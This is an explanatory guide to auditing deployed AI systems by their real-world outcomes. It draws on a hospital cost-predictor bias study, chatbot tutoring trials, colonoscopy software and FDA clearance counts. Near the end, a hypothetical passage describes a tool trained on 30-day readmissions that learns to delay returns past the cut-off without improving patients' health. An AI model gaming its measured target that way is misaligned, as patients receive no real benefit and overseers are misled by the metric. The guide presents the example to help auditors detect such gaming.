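# Auditing deployed AI systems by their real-world outcomes: delay, confounding and missing counterfactuals

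## What an outcome audit is and what it adds to accuracy checks

An outcome audit compares what later happened to the people affected by a deployed AI system with what would have happened without it. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, and lenders use them to decide who gets a loan. The usual evidence that such a system works is its accuracy, meaning how closely its predictions match the records its developers set out to predict. But a system can be accurate and still fail the people it is for. A well-documented example is software that American hospitals used to allocate extra nursing care.

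### A cost predictor in American hospitals

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive and places are limited, so hospitals use software to rank their patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records, a level of access that outside researchers seldom get.

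The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software used one year of insurance claims (diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race) to produce a risk score for the next year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for their own patients who scored above the 55th. The researchers then compared Black and White patients with the same score by how much their care cost in the year of the score and by how sick they were.

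The software did well on cost. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor looking only at these differences of 3 to 4% would probably have passed the software as fair. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

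To see how this affected places in the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict total medical spending. American hospitals spend $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance, distrust and the behaviour of doctors may all contribute to the gap. As Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus wrote in a 2020 commentary, "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper" (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

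An invented example shows how an error-free prediction produces this result. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on one group of patients and $1,600 on another. A patient with four conditions in the first group costs $8,000 a year, the same as a patient with five in the second. Software that predicts costs perfectly gives both patients the same score, although the second is sicker. A better cost model would not help, because the predictions are already correct. As Obermeyer and colleagues wrote, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

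This is also why no check against cost could have exposed the fault. An auditor making such a check has a file with three columns: score, later cost and race. Every measure of cost accuracy, for either group, is calculated from those columns. Two hospitals could have identical files even if equal spending meant equal illness at one, while Black patients at the other received less treatment for the same illness. No calculation on the files could distinguish the two hospitals, however many patients the files contained. To do that, the auditor also needs a measure of illness. The industry's own testing lacked one. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

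### What happened when the researchers changed the label

In machine learning, a label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict. The researchers used their hospital data to train three new models that differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. For the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of all costs and of all illness, and the proportion who were Black.

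| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and all three did reasonably well on the others. A buyer comparing how well they predicted cost would have picked the cost model, which was modestly better. That choice would have cut the Black share of the top group almost in half compared with the illness model. Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

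The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

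Changing one label improved the ranking a great deal, but the 84% measures only how much more closely scores tracked illness. It doesn't measure how many patients avoided a stroke or a hospital stay because the ranking changed. The hospitals linked the ranking to such results by assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. The assumption is plausible, but a very ill patient can gain little from an extra nurse, while somebody less ill gains a lot. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* therefore goes well beyond an accuracy check but is not a full outcome audit. It measured illness separately from cost, but it did not estimate what would have happened without the software, which an outcome audit also requires.

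### Goals, proxies and the gap between them

The *intended goal* of a system is what its owners or the public want from it. For the care-management software, that was better health for patients with complex needs. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that developers train or tune the system on in place of the goal, in this case next year's medical spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* makes the same distinction about the same case, treating medical need as the true outcome of interest and expenditure as a proxy for it. A *specification gap* is a difference between the proxy and the intended goal that lets a system score well on the proxy while failing at the goal. Here the gap arose because some patients had lower spending than others who were equally sick.

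This could happen without anyone being careless. Spending is well measured and already recorded in insurance claims, and the programme aimed partly to save money, so predicting cost was a defensible choice. Spending and illness also rise together across the whole population, which is presumably why cost looked like a good stand-in for illness for so long.

In an outcome audit, an *outcome* is what later happened to a person, measured separately from the proxy. The *lag* is the time between a system's decision and the point when its outcome can be measured. Outcomes in the care-management study were measurable within about a year. Others take many years, and some can never be measured, such as whether an applicant who was refused a bank loan would have repaid it.

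An outcome can be measured separately and still be measured inaccurately. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, which require seeing a doctor. Black patients in the sample made 4.31 outpatient visits a year against 4.94 for White patients, so the count may well have missed some of their illness and understated the gap. Laboratory results and vital signs are stronger evidence. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Several imperfect measures that agree give an auditor better evidence than a single count.

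### Three checks that can disagree

An organisation can ask three questions about whether its AI system is working. The first is whether the predictions match the recorded label, which is the ordinary accuracy check. The second is whether the developers properly tested and documented the system and staff use it as intended. The third is whether the people affected fared better, which only an outcome audit addresses.

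The result of an accuracy check depends on which measure is chosen. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would soon return to hospital. Its data scientists judged it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who does return above a randomly chosen patient who does not. The AUC cleared the usual threshold. The oversight committee then asked how often the model was right when it flagged someone as high-risk, and found that it was wrong most of the time. IHI's *AI Monitoring* notes that if only one or two of ten flagged patients return, staff soon learn to ignore the alerts.

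Both of those numbers still come from comparing predictions with labels. If the model had passed on both, the hospital would have known that the model could identify patients likely to return, but not whether anyone had prevented a return. IHI therefore lists patient outcomes as a separate thing to monitor, alongside statistical performance and whether clinicians use the tool. It also warns that most health systems lack the time and staff to link predictions to later clinical events.

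Checking how people do the work can explain a disappointing outcome, but it cannot replace measuring the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. An auditor who knows this can locate the failure between the tool's suggestion and the caseworker's decision. A process check is more misleading when staff follow every recommendation and complete all the paperwork, but the recommendations help nobody. The hospitals in the care-management case could have followed their enrolment procedure exactly and still passed over sicker patients.

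### Two outcomes, of which one is always missing

Asking whether people fared better with a system means comparing their outcomes with what would have happened without it. In standard statistical notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome if the system is in use, and Y(0) is their outcome if it is not. If Y is days in hospital next year, and a patient would spend seven days there with the system and ten without it, then Y(1) = 7 and Y(0) = 10, and the system reduces that patient's time in hospital by three days.

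Nobody can check that subtraction for a real patient, because once the hospital has used the system on her, it can record Y(1) but not Y(0). The missing value is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened to the same person under the other decision or without the system. Better record-keeping cannot supply it, and neither can looking at the same patient a year earlier, when she was younger and her illness was at a different stage.

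An audit therefore aims at an average. The *effect* of a system is the average difference between outcomes with it and outcomes without it, for a stated group of people:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over the group. Averages are easier to estimate than individual differences because we can estimate the average of Y(1) from one set of people and the average of Y(0) from another, provided the two sets are comparable.

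To use the formula, the auditor must also specify what "without it" means. A hospital that switches off its software goes back to choosing patients by doctors' referrals or a priority list. Liu and colleagues borrow the phrase "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this fallback, which in many agencies is a set of manual rules about who qualifies. The audit's result depends on the comparison, since the same system can do better than random selection but worse than an experienced nurse.

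An invented example with six patients shows what goes wrong when the two sets are not comparable. Suppose a system has placed the three sickest patients in a care programme. Y(1) is now the number of hospital days a patient would have with the programme, and Y(0) the number without it. The table lists both values for every patient, although a real hospital could observe only one of them.

| Patient | Days without the programme, Y(0) | Days with the programme, Y(1) | Enrolled? | Days the hospital records |
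|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| B | 10 | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| C | 8 | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | No | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | No | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | No | 1 |

The average of Y(0) is 6 days and the average of Y(1) is 5, so the programme reduces time in hospital by an average of one day across the six patients. But the hospital sees only the last column, where enrolled patients average 8 days and the others 2, so a simple comparison makes the programme appear to add six days. In general, the observed difference equals the effect on the enrolled patients plus the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the programme. Here, the effect is −2 days and the existing difference is 10 − 2 = 8 days, which add up to 6.

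Prior sickness is the *confounder* in this example, a factor that influences both who is exposed to the system and how they fare, and so distorts a comparison. Deployed AI systems tend to produce confounding because they are meant to treat people differently according to how they are likely to fare. A system that sends help to the sickest will look harmful, while one that enrols patients who keep their appointments may look better than it is, because those patients would probably have done well anyway. An auditor can adjust directly only for confounders that appear in the records, and cannot tell from the data alone which ones are missing. In the commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, Kusner and Loftus make the related point that many different causal models can fit the same data, so an analyst needs experiments and expert knowledge to choose among them.

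Random assignment removes the problem. If a coin toss decides who enters the programme, the choice doesn't depend on sickness or any other patient trait, including those nobody has thought to measure. The difference that would have existed anyway is then zero on average. In the invented example, there are twenty ways to choose three patients out of six, and the mean result over all twenty is exactly −1 day, the true effect. A single draw from a group this small can still mislead badly. Picking A, B and C gives +6 days, and picking D, E and F gives −8. Such lopsided draws become very unlikely with thousands of patients, so a randomised audit needs a large sample as well as random assignment.

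### How rare such audits are

Outcome audits are easier to count in medicine than in most fields, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI devices it has cleared and researchers enter clinical trials in public registries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) is one such count, covering every AI device on the list up to 5 December 2025. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results. They found an evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, for three devices (0.2%).

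The count comes from searches of ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so it could miss a trial in a foreign registry or one that does not name the device. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of devices. A fairer objection is that some of these products may not need a trial with deaths as the endpoint. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and software that only sharpens an image affects survival only indirectly. The objection is weaker for tools that rank patients by how urgently they need treatment.

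The regulator's requirements are part of the reason. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* explains that this clearance means a device is substantially equivalent to existing products, not that it improves patients' health. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that 668 had come through 510(k), while only six reported a randomised trial.

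Studies of how well the devices perform are far more common. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 505 of 903 devices, or 55.9%, had a clinical performance study at the time of clearance. The samples differ, so the comparison with 0.2% is rough. Outside medicine, Liu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in criminal justice, education and social services, where developers benchmark most systems for predictive accuracy and no mechanism exists to hold anyone accountable for whether the results are beneficial.

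Organisations that want to look at outcomes have little to guide them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with specialists from government, industry and universities. The report mainly concerns generative AI. It records what practitioners feel they lack and does not measure how common those gaps are.

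Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and sometimes have no clear idea of what to measure. Several of the complaints apply directly to outcome audits. Verified correct answers for checking a deployed system are often late, expensive or nonexistent. Some measurements require long-term tracking and extra record-keeping. There are no settled metrics for whether a system benefits people, a gap that Rao and colleagues list under the only heading in their scheme that covers whether a system promotes "human flourishing". Workshop participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline to compare a deployed system with, and one asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

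## Choosing the outcome and mapping the steps that lead to it

Before collecting any data, an auditor has to choose an outcome. Hospitals, lenders and schools keep many records, but most would make poor audit outcomes. The auditor can use five tests to rule out the worst candidates.

### Five tests for an outcome

The outcome should matter in itself, not just because it usually accompanies something that does. The adenoma detection rate, a common measure in trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy, is doubtful on this test. It is the share of bowel examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which the software raised the detection rate by 20%. Most of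 the gain came from very small growths. A separate analysis of seven trials found no significant effect on advanced adenomas, which carry the highest risk of cancer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that higher detection rates reduce later bowel cancer and death. But a gain made up mostly of tiny growths may not bring the same benefit.

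The outcome should be one that the developers have not trained or tuned the system on. Medical spending did not meet this criterion in the care-management study because it was the software's training label. A developer who builds twenty versions of a tool and keeps the one with the fewest readmissions has tuned it on readmissions, even if no version used them as a label.

Neither the system nor the staff who see its output should be able to change how the outcome is recorded. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used polyp-detecting software. The main outcome was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which the doctors sized by eye against an instrument. A doctor who has just seen the software highlight a 4 mm polyp might write down 5. Nothing suggests that these doctors did so, but having the polyps sized by a second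 reader who didn't know whether the software was on would rule this out. In criminal justice, Liu and colleagues note that re-arrest, a common stand-in for reoffending, also depends on how heavily the police patrol an area.

Records of the outcome should cover everyone in the audit. The Norwegian registry uses a form to collect patients' reports of how painful the examination was, but only 2,341 of 5,013 patients (46.7%) returned it, so the researchers left pain out of their analysis. They also left out the time a doctor spends withdrawing the instrument, because they had it only for patients who had no biopsy or polyp removal. The missing times are a worse problem than ordinary missing data because software that finds more polyps changes which patients have a recorded time, so a comparison of times would be between different kinds of patients.

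Finally, the outcome has to occur soon enough and often enough to measure. Suppose a hospital tool cuts both readmissions and deaths by a tenth. If 20% of patients normally return within 30 days, the audit needs about 6,000 patients with the tool and 6,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in readmissions (80% *power*). If 2% normally die within 30 days, it needs about 73,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the drop in deaths.

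### Candidates for a hospital and for a lender

The table applies the tests to a hospital tool that warns staff about patients at risk, and to a lender's credit-scoring system.

| Candidate | Matters in itself? | Separate from training? | Hard to alter? | Covers everyone? | Soon and frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered | No | Usually | No, a click is enough | Only patients with an alert | Yes |
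| Diagnoses | Partly | Often not | No, alerts prompt tests | Only patients who have tests | Yes |
| Readmission | Largely | Depends on the tool | Partly | Misses deaths and other hospitals | Yes |
| Death | Yes | Depends on the tool | Yes | Yes, with a death register | Soon, but rare |
| Default | Mainly to the lender | No | Partly, by rescheduling loans | Only people who got a loan | Often a year or more |
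| Borrower's hardship | Yes | Usually | Yes, if an outsider asks | Only people who reply | Months |
| Fate of refused applicants | Yes | Usually | Yes, with outside records | Only people the auditor can trace | Months or years |

Measuring outcomes only among diagnosed patients is risky because an AI tool can change who gets diagnosed. For example, when a tool warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors order tests, which may find mild cases that previously went unrecorded. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 sepsis cases a year, of whom 20 died, and with the tool it also records 50 mild cases, who all survive. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20% to 13%, although the tool has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all inpatients, diagnosed or not, avoids the problem.

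Readmission has a different flaw, because a patient who dies at home on the fifth day counts as not readmitted. An auditor can instead count the days each patient spends alive and out of hospital over the next three months. That measure treats death as the worst result and uses information from every patient, so it needs a smaller sample than counting deaths alone. Answered alerts and diagnoses are still worth recording, but as steps toward the outcome.

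If the lender measures only default, borrowers who repay by skipping rent or taking out a second loan count as successes. Someone has to ask borrowers about hardship, preferably someone other than the lender, since borrowers have reason to hide trouble from the company that sets their credit limit. Refused applicants have no repayment record for the loan they sought. Liu and colleagues cite research in which tests on approved applicants gave wrong estimates of both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for all applicants. An auditor with access to credit files can see whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and at what price, but not whether they would have repaid the original loan.

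None of the lender's candidate outcomes passes every test, which is common. Liu and colleagues distinguish goals that nobody can observe, such as true offending, from goals that are observable but expensive to measure, such as a patient's needs, which require a detailed assessment. More money helps only with the second kind. For goals that nobody can observe, they suggest checking whether a conclusion holds across several imperfect outcomes and under different plausible assumptions about how each outcome relates to the goal.

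### Outcomes to measure with the system taken away

A tutoring chatbot is meant to make pupils better at mathematics. The marks they earn while using it reflect both their own skill and the chatbot's, so the auditor has to test pupils without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils this way in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

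An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. At a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics in each of three year groups. A teacher first reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

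The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only textbooks and notes, some had "GPT Base", a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had "GPT Tutor". GPT Tutor used the same model, but gave it the correct solution, a teacher's notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Independent graders marked the work without knowing the pupils. The table gives the estimated marks out of 100. For the two chatbot groups, these are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

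| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

An auditor with only the practice marks would have reported gains of 48% for GPT Base and 127% for GPT Tutor. On the exam, pupils who practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those with textbooks, a loss of 5.4 marks. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the effects the data don't rule out) of 1.1 to 9.7 marks lost. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 marks to a gain of 2.1, so the hints prevented most of the harm but didn't clearly improve on textbooks.

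Asking the pupils would not have helped, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

GPT Base was also often wrong, giving the correct answer only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it the 57 practice problems. Its logical errors lowered pupils' practice marks but did not measurably lower their marks on the matching exam problems. If pupils had studied the faulty solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most pupils were copying.

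For some jobs, the assisted mark is the right one to use because people will always have a chatbot, much as they have calculators. That argument is weak where people must catch the system's mistakes, or where the organisation is paying for the skill itself, as a school is. A more accurate chatbot does not remove the problem either. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems with GPT-5 available to help, and supplied the model with the correct solutions. After about ten minutes, they removed the model without warning.

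In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for those who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, and people with the AI could reach three by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people without the AI and only 6 of 191 with it, so the group without it was filtered much more heavily. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers selected participants by a test taken before anyone had the AI, and exclusions were about equal in the two groups. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant.

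The evidence is less clear on how long such losses last. The Turkish exam took place in the same session as the practice. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee practised on a maths platform, with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers, and took a test a week later. Among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the material from the first exercise, a marginally significant gain.

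Evidence conflicts on whether experienced professionals lose skill after they start using AI. After Polish clinics introduced polyp-detecting software, doctors' adenoma detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's report on a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), cautioned that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so workload might explain the drop. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in Norway. In both countries, patients care about the polyps found during their own examination, so an auditor should measure detection with the software running. A hospital that wants to know how it would cope with an outage also needs to measure detection without the software.

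### Writing down the chain before the audit

When an outcome fails to improve, the auditor can't tell from the outcome alone which step went wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend a tool from social programme evaluation called the program logic model, a diagram that connects an organisation's resources and activities to its goals. For a deployed AI system, the chain runs from the proxy to the system's output, then to the human response, the action and the outcome. The auditor writes down this chain in advance, with a measurement for every link.

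The table maps the steps for a hypothetical tool that flags heart patients likely to return to hospital, so that a nurse can visit them at home. The hospital discharges 10,000 heart patients a year, and 1,200 of them would normally return within 30 days.

| Link | Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Whether readmission tracks patients' health equally well in each group | Good match |
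| Output | Share of flagged patients who would return without a visit | 1,000 flagged, 25% would return |
| Human response | Flags that change the nurse's plan | 600 |
| Action | Visits that take place within a week | 400 |
| Outcome | Returns prevented, against a comparison group | 20 |

If nurses choose among the flagged patients without regard to risk, 100 of the 400 they visit would have returned without a visit. Suppose a visit prevents one return in five. The programme then prevents 20 returns, and the readmission rate falls from 12% to 11.8%. Detecting a change that small would take about 410,000 patients in each group. The hospital can work this out before it spends anything on an audit, and can also see where improvement would help most. Visiting all 1,000 flagged patients would prevent 50 returns, as would making the 400 visits two and a half times as effective.

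The share of patients who would return without a visit is a counterfactual. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the tool for a few months and record its flags without showing them to anyone. Measuring the human response requires checking whether a flag changed what the nurse did, as well as whether she accepted it, because she may accept a flag for a patient she had already planned to visit. An auditor also can't count every override that turned out badly as a mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that outcomes depend partly on chance, so a sensible decision can end badly.

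Decision-makers can also respond to the same score differently for different groups, and an auditor who checks only the scores would miss this. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial without a cash payment. A before-and-after study that Liu and colleagues describe found that judges became more lenient overall, but the increase was larger for White defendants than for Black defendants, by 30% among those with low scores and 62% among those with moderate scores.

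Writing down the chain of steps early also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If the outcome hasn't changed, somebody can nearly always find a step that improved and present it as the real aim. IHI advises hospitals to specify which measures a team must report, how often, and which results trigger a formal re-evaluation. Some hospitals assign each model jointly to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist, so that someone is clearly responsible for most of the steps.

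### Reading the pattern of results

An auditor who measures every step leading to the outcome can look for the step where the process fails. Each pattern in the measurements suggests a fault, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

| Pattern | Fault it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match the label and staff act on them, but people with equal scores differ in need, or the outcome is flat | Wrong objective | Uneven recording of need between groups; an action that doesn't work |
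| The system misses many cases, or most of its flags are wrong | Inaccurate model | Late or faulty labels; staff who prevented the predicted event |
| Predictions are accurate, but few decisions change | Advice ignored | Staff who had already planned the same action; staff with better information; no time to respond |
| Staff carry out the action, but the outcome is flat | No effective action available | Help that also reached the comparison group; help aimed at people who can't benefit; too short a wait |
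| The estimate is compatible with both a useful benefit and a real harm | Too little data | Patchy use of the system; a benefit in one group that offsets harm in another |

Accuracy failures are usually the easiest to recognise. In an outside evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. An auditor should still ask what staff did after the alerts. If early treatment after an alert had prevented some cases, those patients would not have been counted as having sepsis, and the share of cases missed would have looked higher than it was.

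Low uptake is easier to measure than to interpret. The employment caseworkers who largely ignored their software's suggestions may have been stubborn, or they may have had information about the jobseekers that the software lacked. An auditor can compare cases where staff overrode the advice with similar cases where they followed it. If results were better where staff overrode the advice, they probably had useful information.

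A wrong objective and an ineffective action are the hardest faults to tell apart, because in both cases staff follow the system and nobody fares better. The organisation can distinguish them with a small experiment that offers the same help to a random sample of people whom the system did not flag. If they benefit and the flagged people don't, the system is choosing the wrong people. If neither group benefits, a better ranking won't help.

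Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are likely to leave school early. An observational study suggested that it had weak or no effects on pupils' success. The researchers also found that targeting help with information about the school and district could work as well as using individual risk scores. If most of the risk comes from the school, telling a counsellor which pupil is at risk adds little. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but in Georgia the data came with a defined programme of advice.

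Auditors often conclude that a system has no effect when they have too little data to detect one. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase for each of two groups of doctors, one less experienced and one more experienced. They aimed for 80% power to detect a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, that requires about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase, which the plan reaches only with both groups combined. Within one group, they would have had about a 50% chance of detecting such a rise.

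After the software was switched off, the seven less experienced doctors performed only 476 colonoscopies, and three of them performed 25 or fewer. Their odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 mm were 1.03 times what they had been before the software arrived (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their starting detection rate was 31.9%, so the interval corresponds to rates from about 27% to 39%. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss of skill nearly as large as the drop reported in Poland, although the two studies used different measures.

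Good results need as much scrutiny as bad ones. New Jersey replaced judges' discretion with an algorithmic assessment in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that such tools often come with wider reforms, which makes their effect hard to isolate. If the outcome improves but the chain of steps shows that few decisions followed the system's advice, the auditor should look for another cause.

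### When the audited outcome becomes a target

After an audit finds a fault, the developer's obvious next step is to train the next version on the outcome that the auditor measured. This can be worthwhile, as it was when the care-management company added health to its label, but the outcome is then no longer separate from training and will usually reveal less in the next audit. Goodhart's law, as it is popularly stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control.

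Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a tool and keeps the one with the best measured outcome. The versions' true effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the chosen version will look 4.2 points better than a typical version but will be only 0.8 points better, because chance accounts for four fifths of the variance in measured results. A new audit with new patients would correct this overestimate.

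Fresh data don't help when a system has learned to improve the measure without improving the outcome it is meant to track. At a hypothetical hospital, 120 of every 1,000 patients return within 30 days and another 80 return in the next 30. A tool trained to cut 30-day readmissions might learn to concentrate nurse visits in the first month, delaying 40 of those returns from the third or fourth week to the fifth or sixth. The 30-day rate would fall from 12% to 8%, but the 60-day rate would remain 20%.

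In the Tennessee experiment, the target improved more than the goal. Oreopoulos and colleagues required a randomly chosen group of pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on, a common sign that a pupil has mastered a topic. The rule raised the share who got three in a row in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not, on its own, produce clear gains on the test a week later. Pupils who couldn't move on kept answering until they had a streak, and attempted 4.62 more questions on average. A streak reached after many tries is weaker evidence of understanding than one reached at the start.

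Auditing several outcomes makes this kind of drift easier to notice. In the hospital example, the 60-day rate would have shown the shift at once. But a developer can train on several outcomes as easily as on one, and each extra outcome adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" change is about 40%, even if the system has affected none of them.

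The auditor can also keep some outcomes secret from the developer. This works best for the first audit or two, because every published result reveals part of what the auditor measures, and the developer can't repair a fault without learning something about it. As a practical compromise, the auditor can disclose an outcome once it has revealed a fault, let the developer use it, and add a new secret outcome for the next audit.

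Having an outside body measure the outcome removes the developer's influence over the records, but only if that body takes the measurements itself. The hired graders in Turkey met this condition because they marked every exam. The Norwegian trial used a national registry, but the doctors using the software supplied the polyp sizes. Outside bodies also depend on companies for access, and Liu and colleagues note that vendors rarely disclose their systems' inputs or methods, which they protect as trade secrets. Collecting new outcomes independently avoids some of that dependence, but in areas such as policing and child welfare it can increase scrutiny of people who are already closely watched.

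## Comparing by random assignment

After choosing an outcome, an auditor needs a comparison group of people without the system. Random assignment provides a group that differs from the people with the system only by chance, but the auditor has to decide what to assign at random. Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, faced that decision twice in 2025 while testing AI Consult. The tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and flag possible mistakes.

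### What to randomise

Randomising individual patients would have given Penda the most precise result for a given number of patients. But clinicians learn from the tool. If it reminds a clinician to check one child's heart rate in the morning, she may well check another child's in the afternoon, when the tool is off. The comparison patients then get part of the benefit and the measured effect shrinks, a problem known as contamination. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore randomised Penda's clinical officers instead of individual patients. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who see patients on their own.

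Randomising staff stops contamination between one clinician's patients, but colleagues still talk to each other. After Penda's earlier study of the tool, one user thought the better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of this. It is also the right choice when a system changes something that everyone at a site shares, such as a waiting list. However, it leaves few units to randomise. Sixteen clinics make two groups of eight, so a single unusual clinic can distort the comparison.

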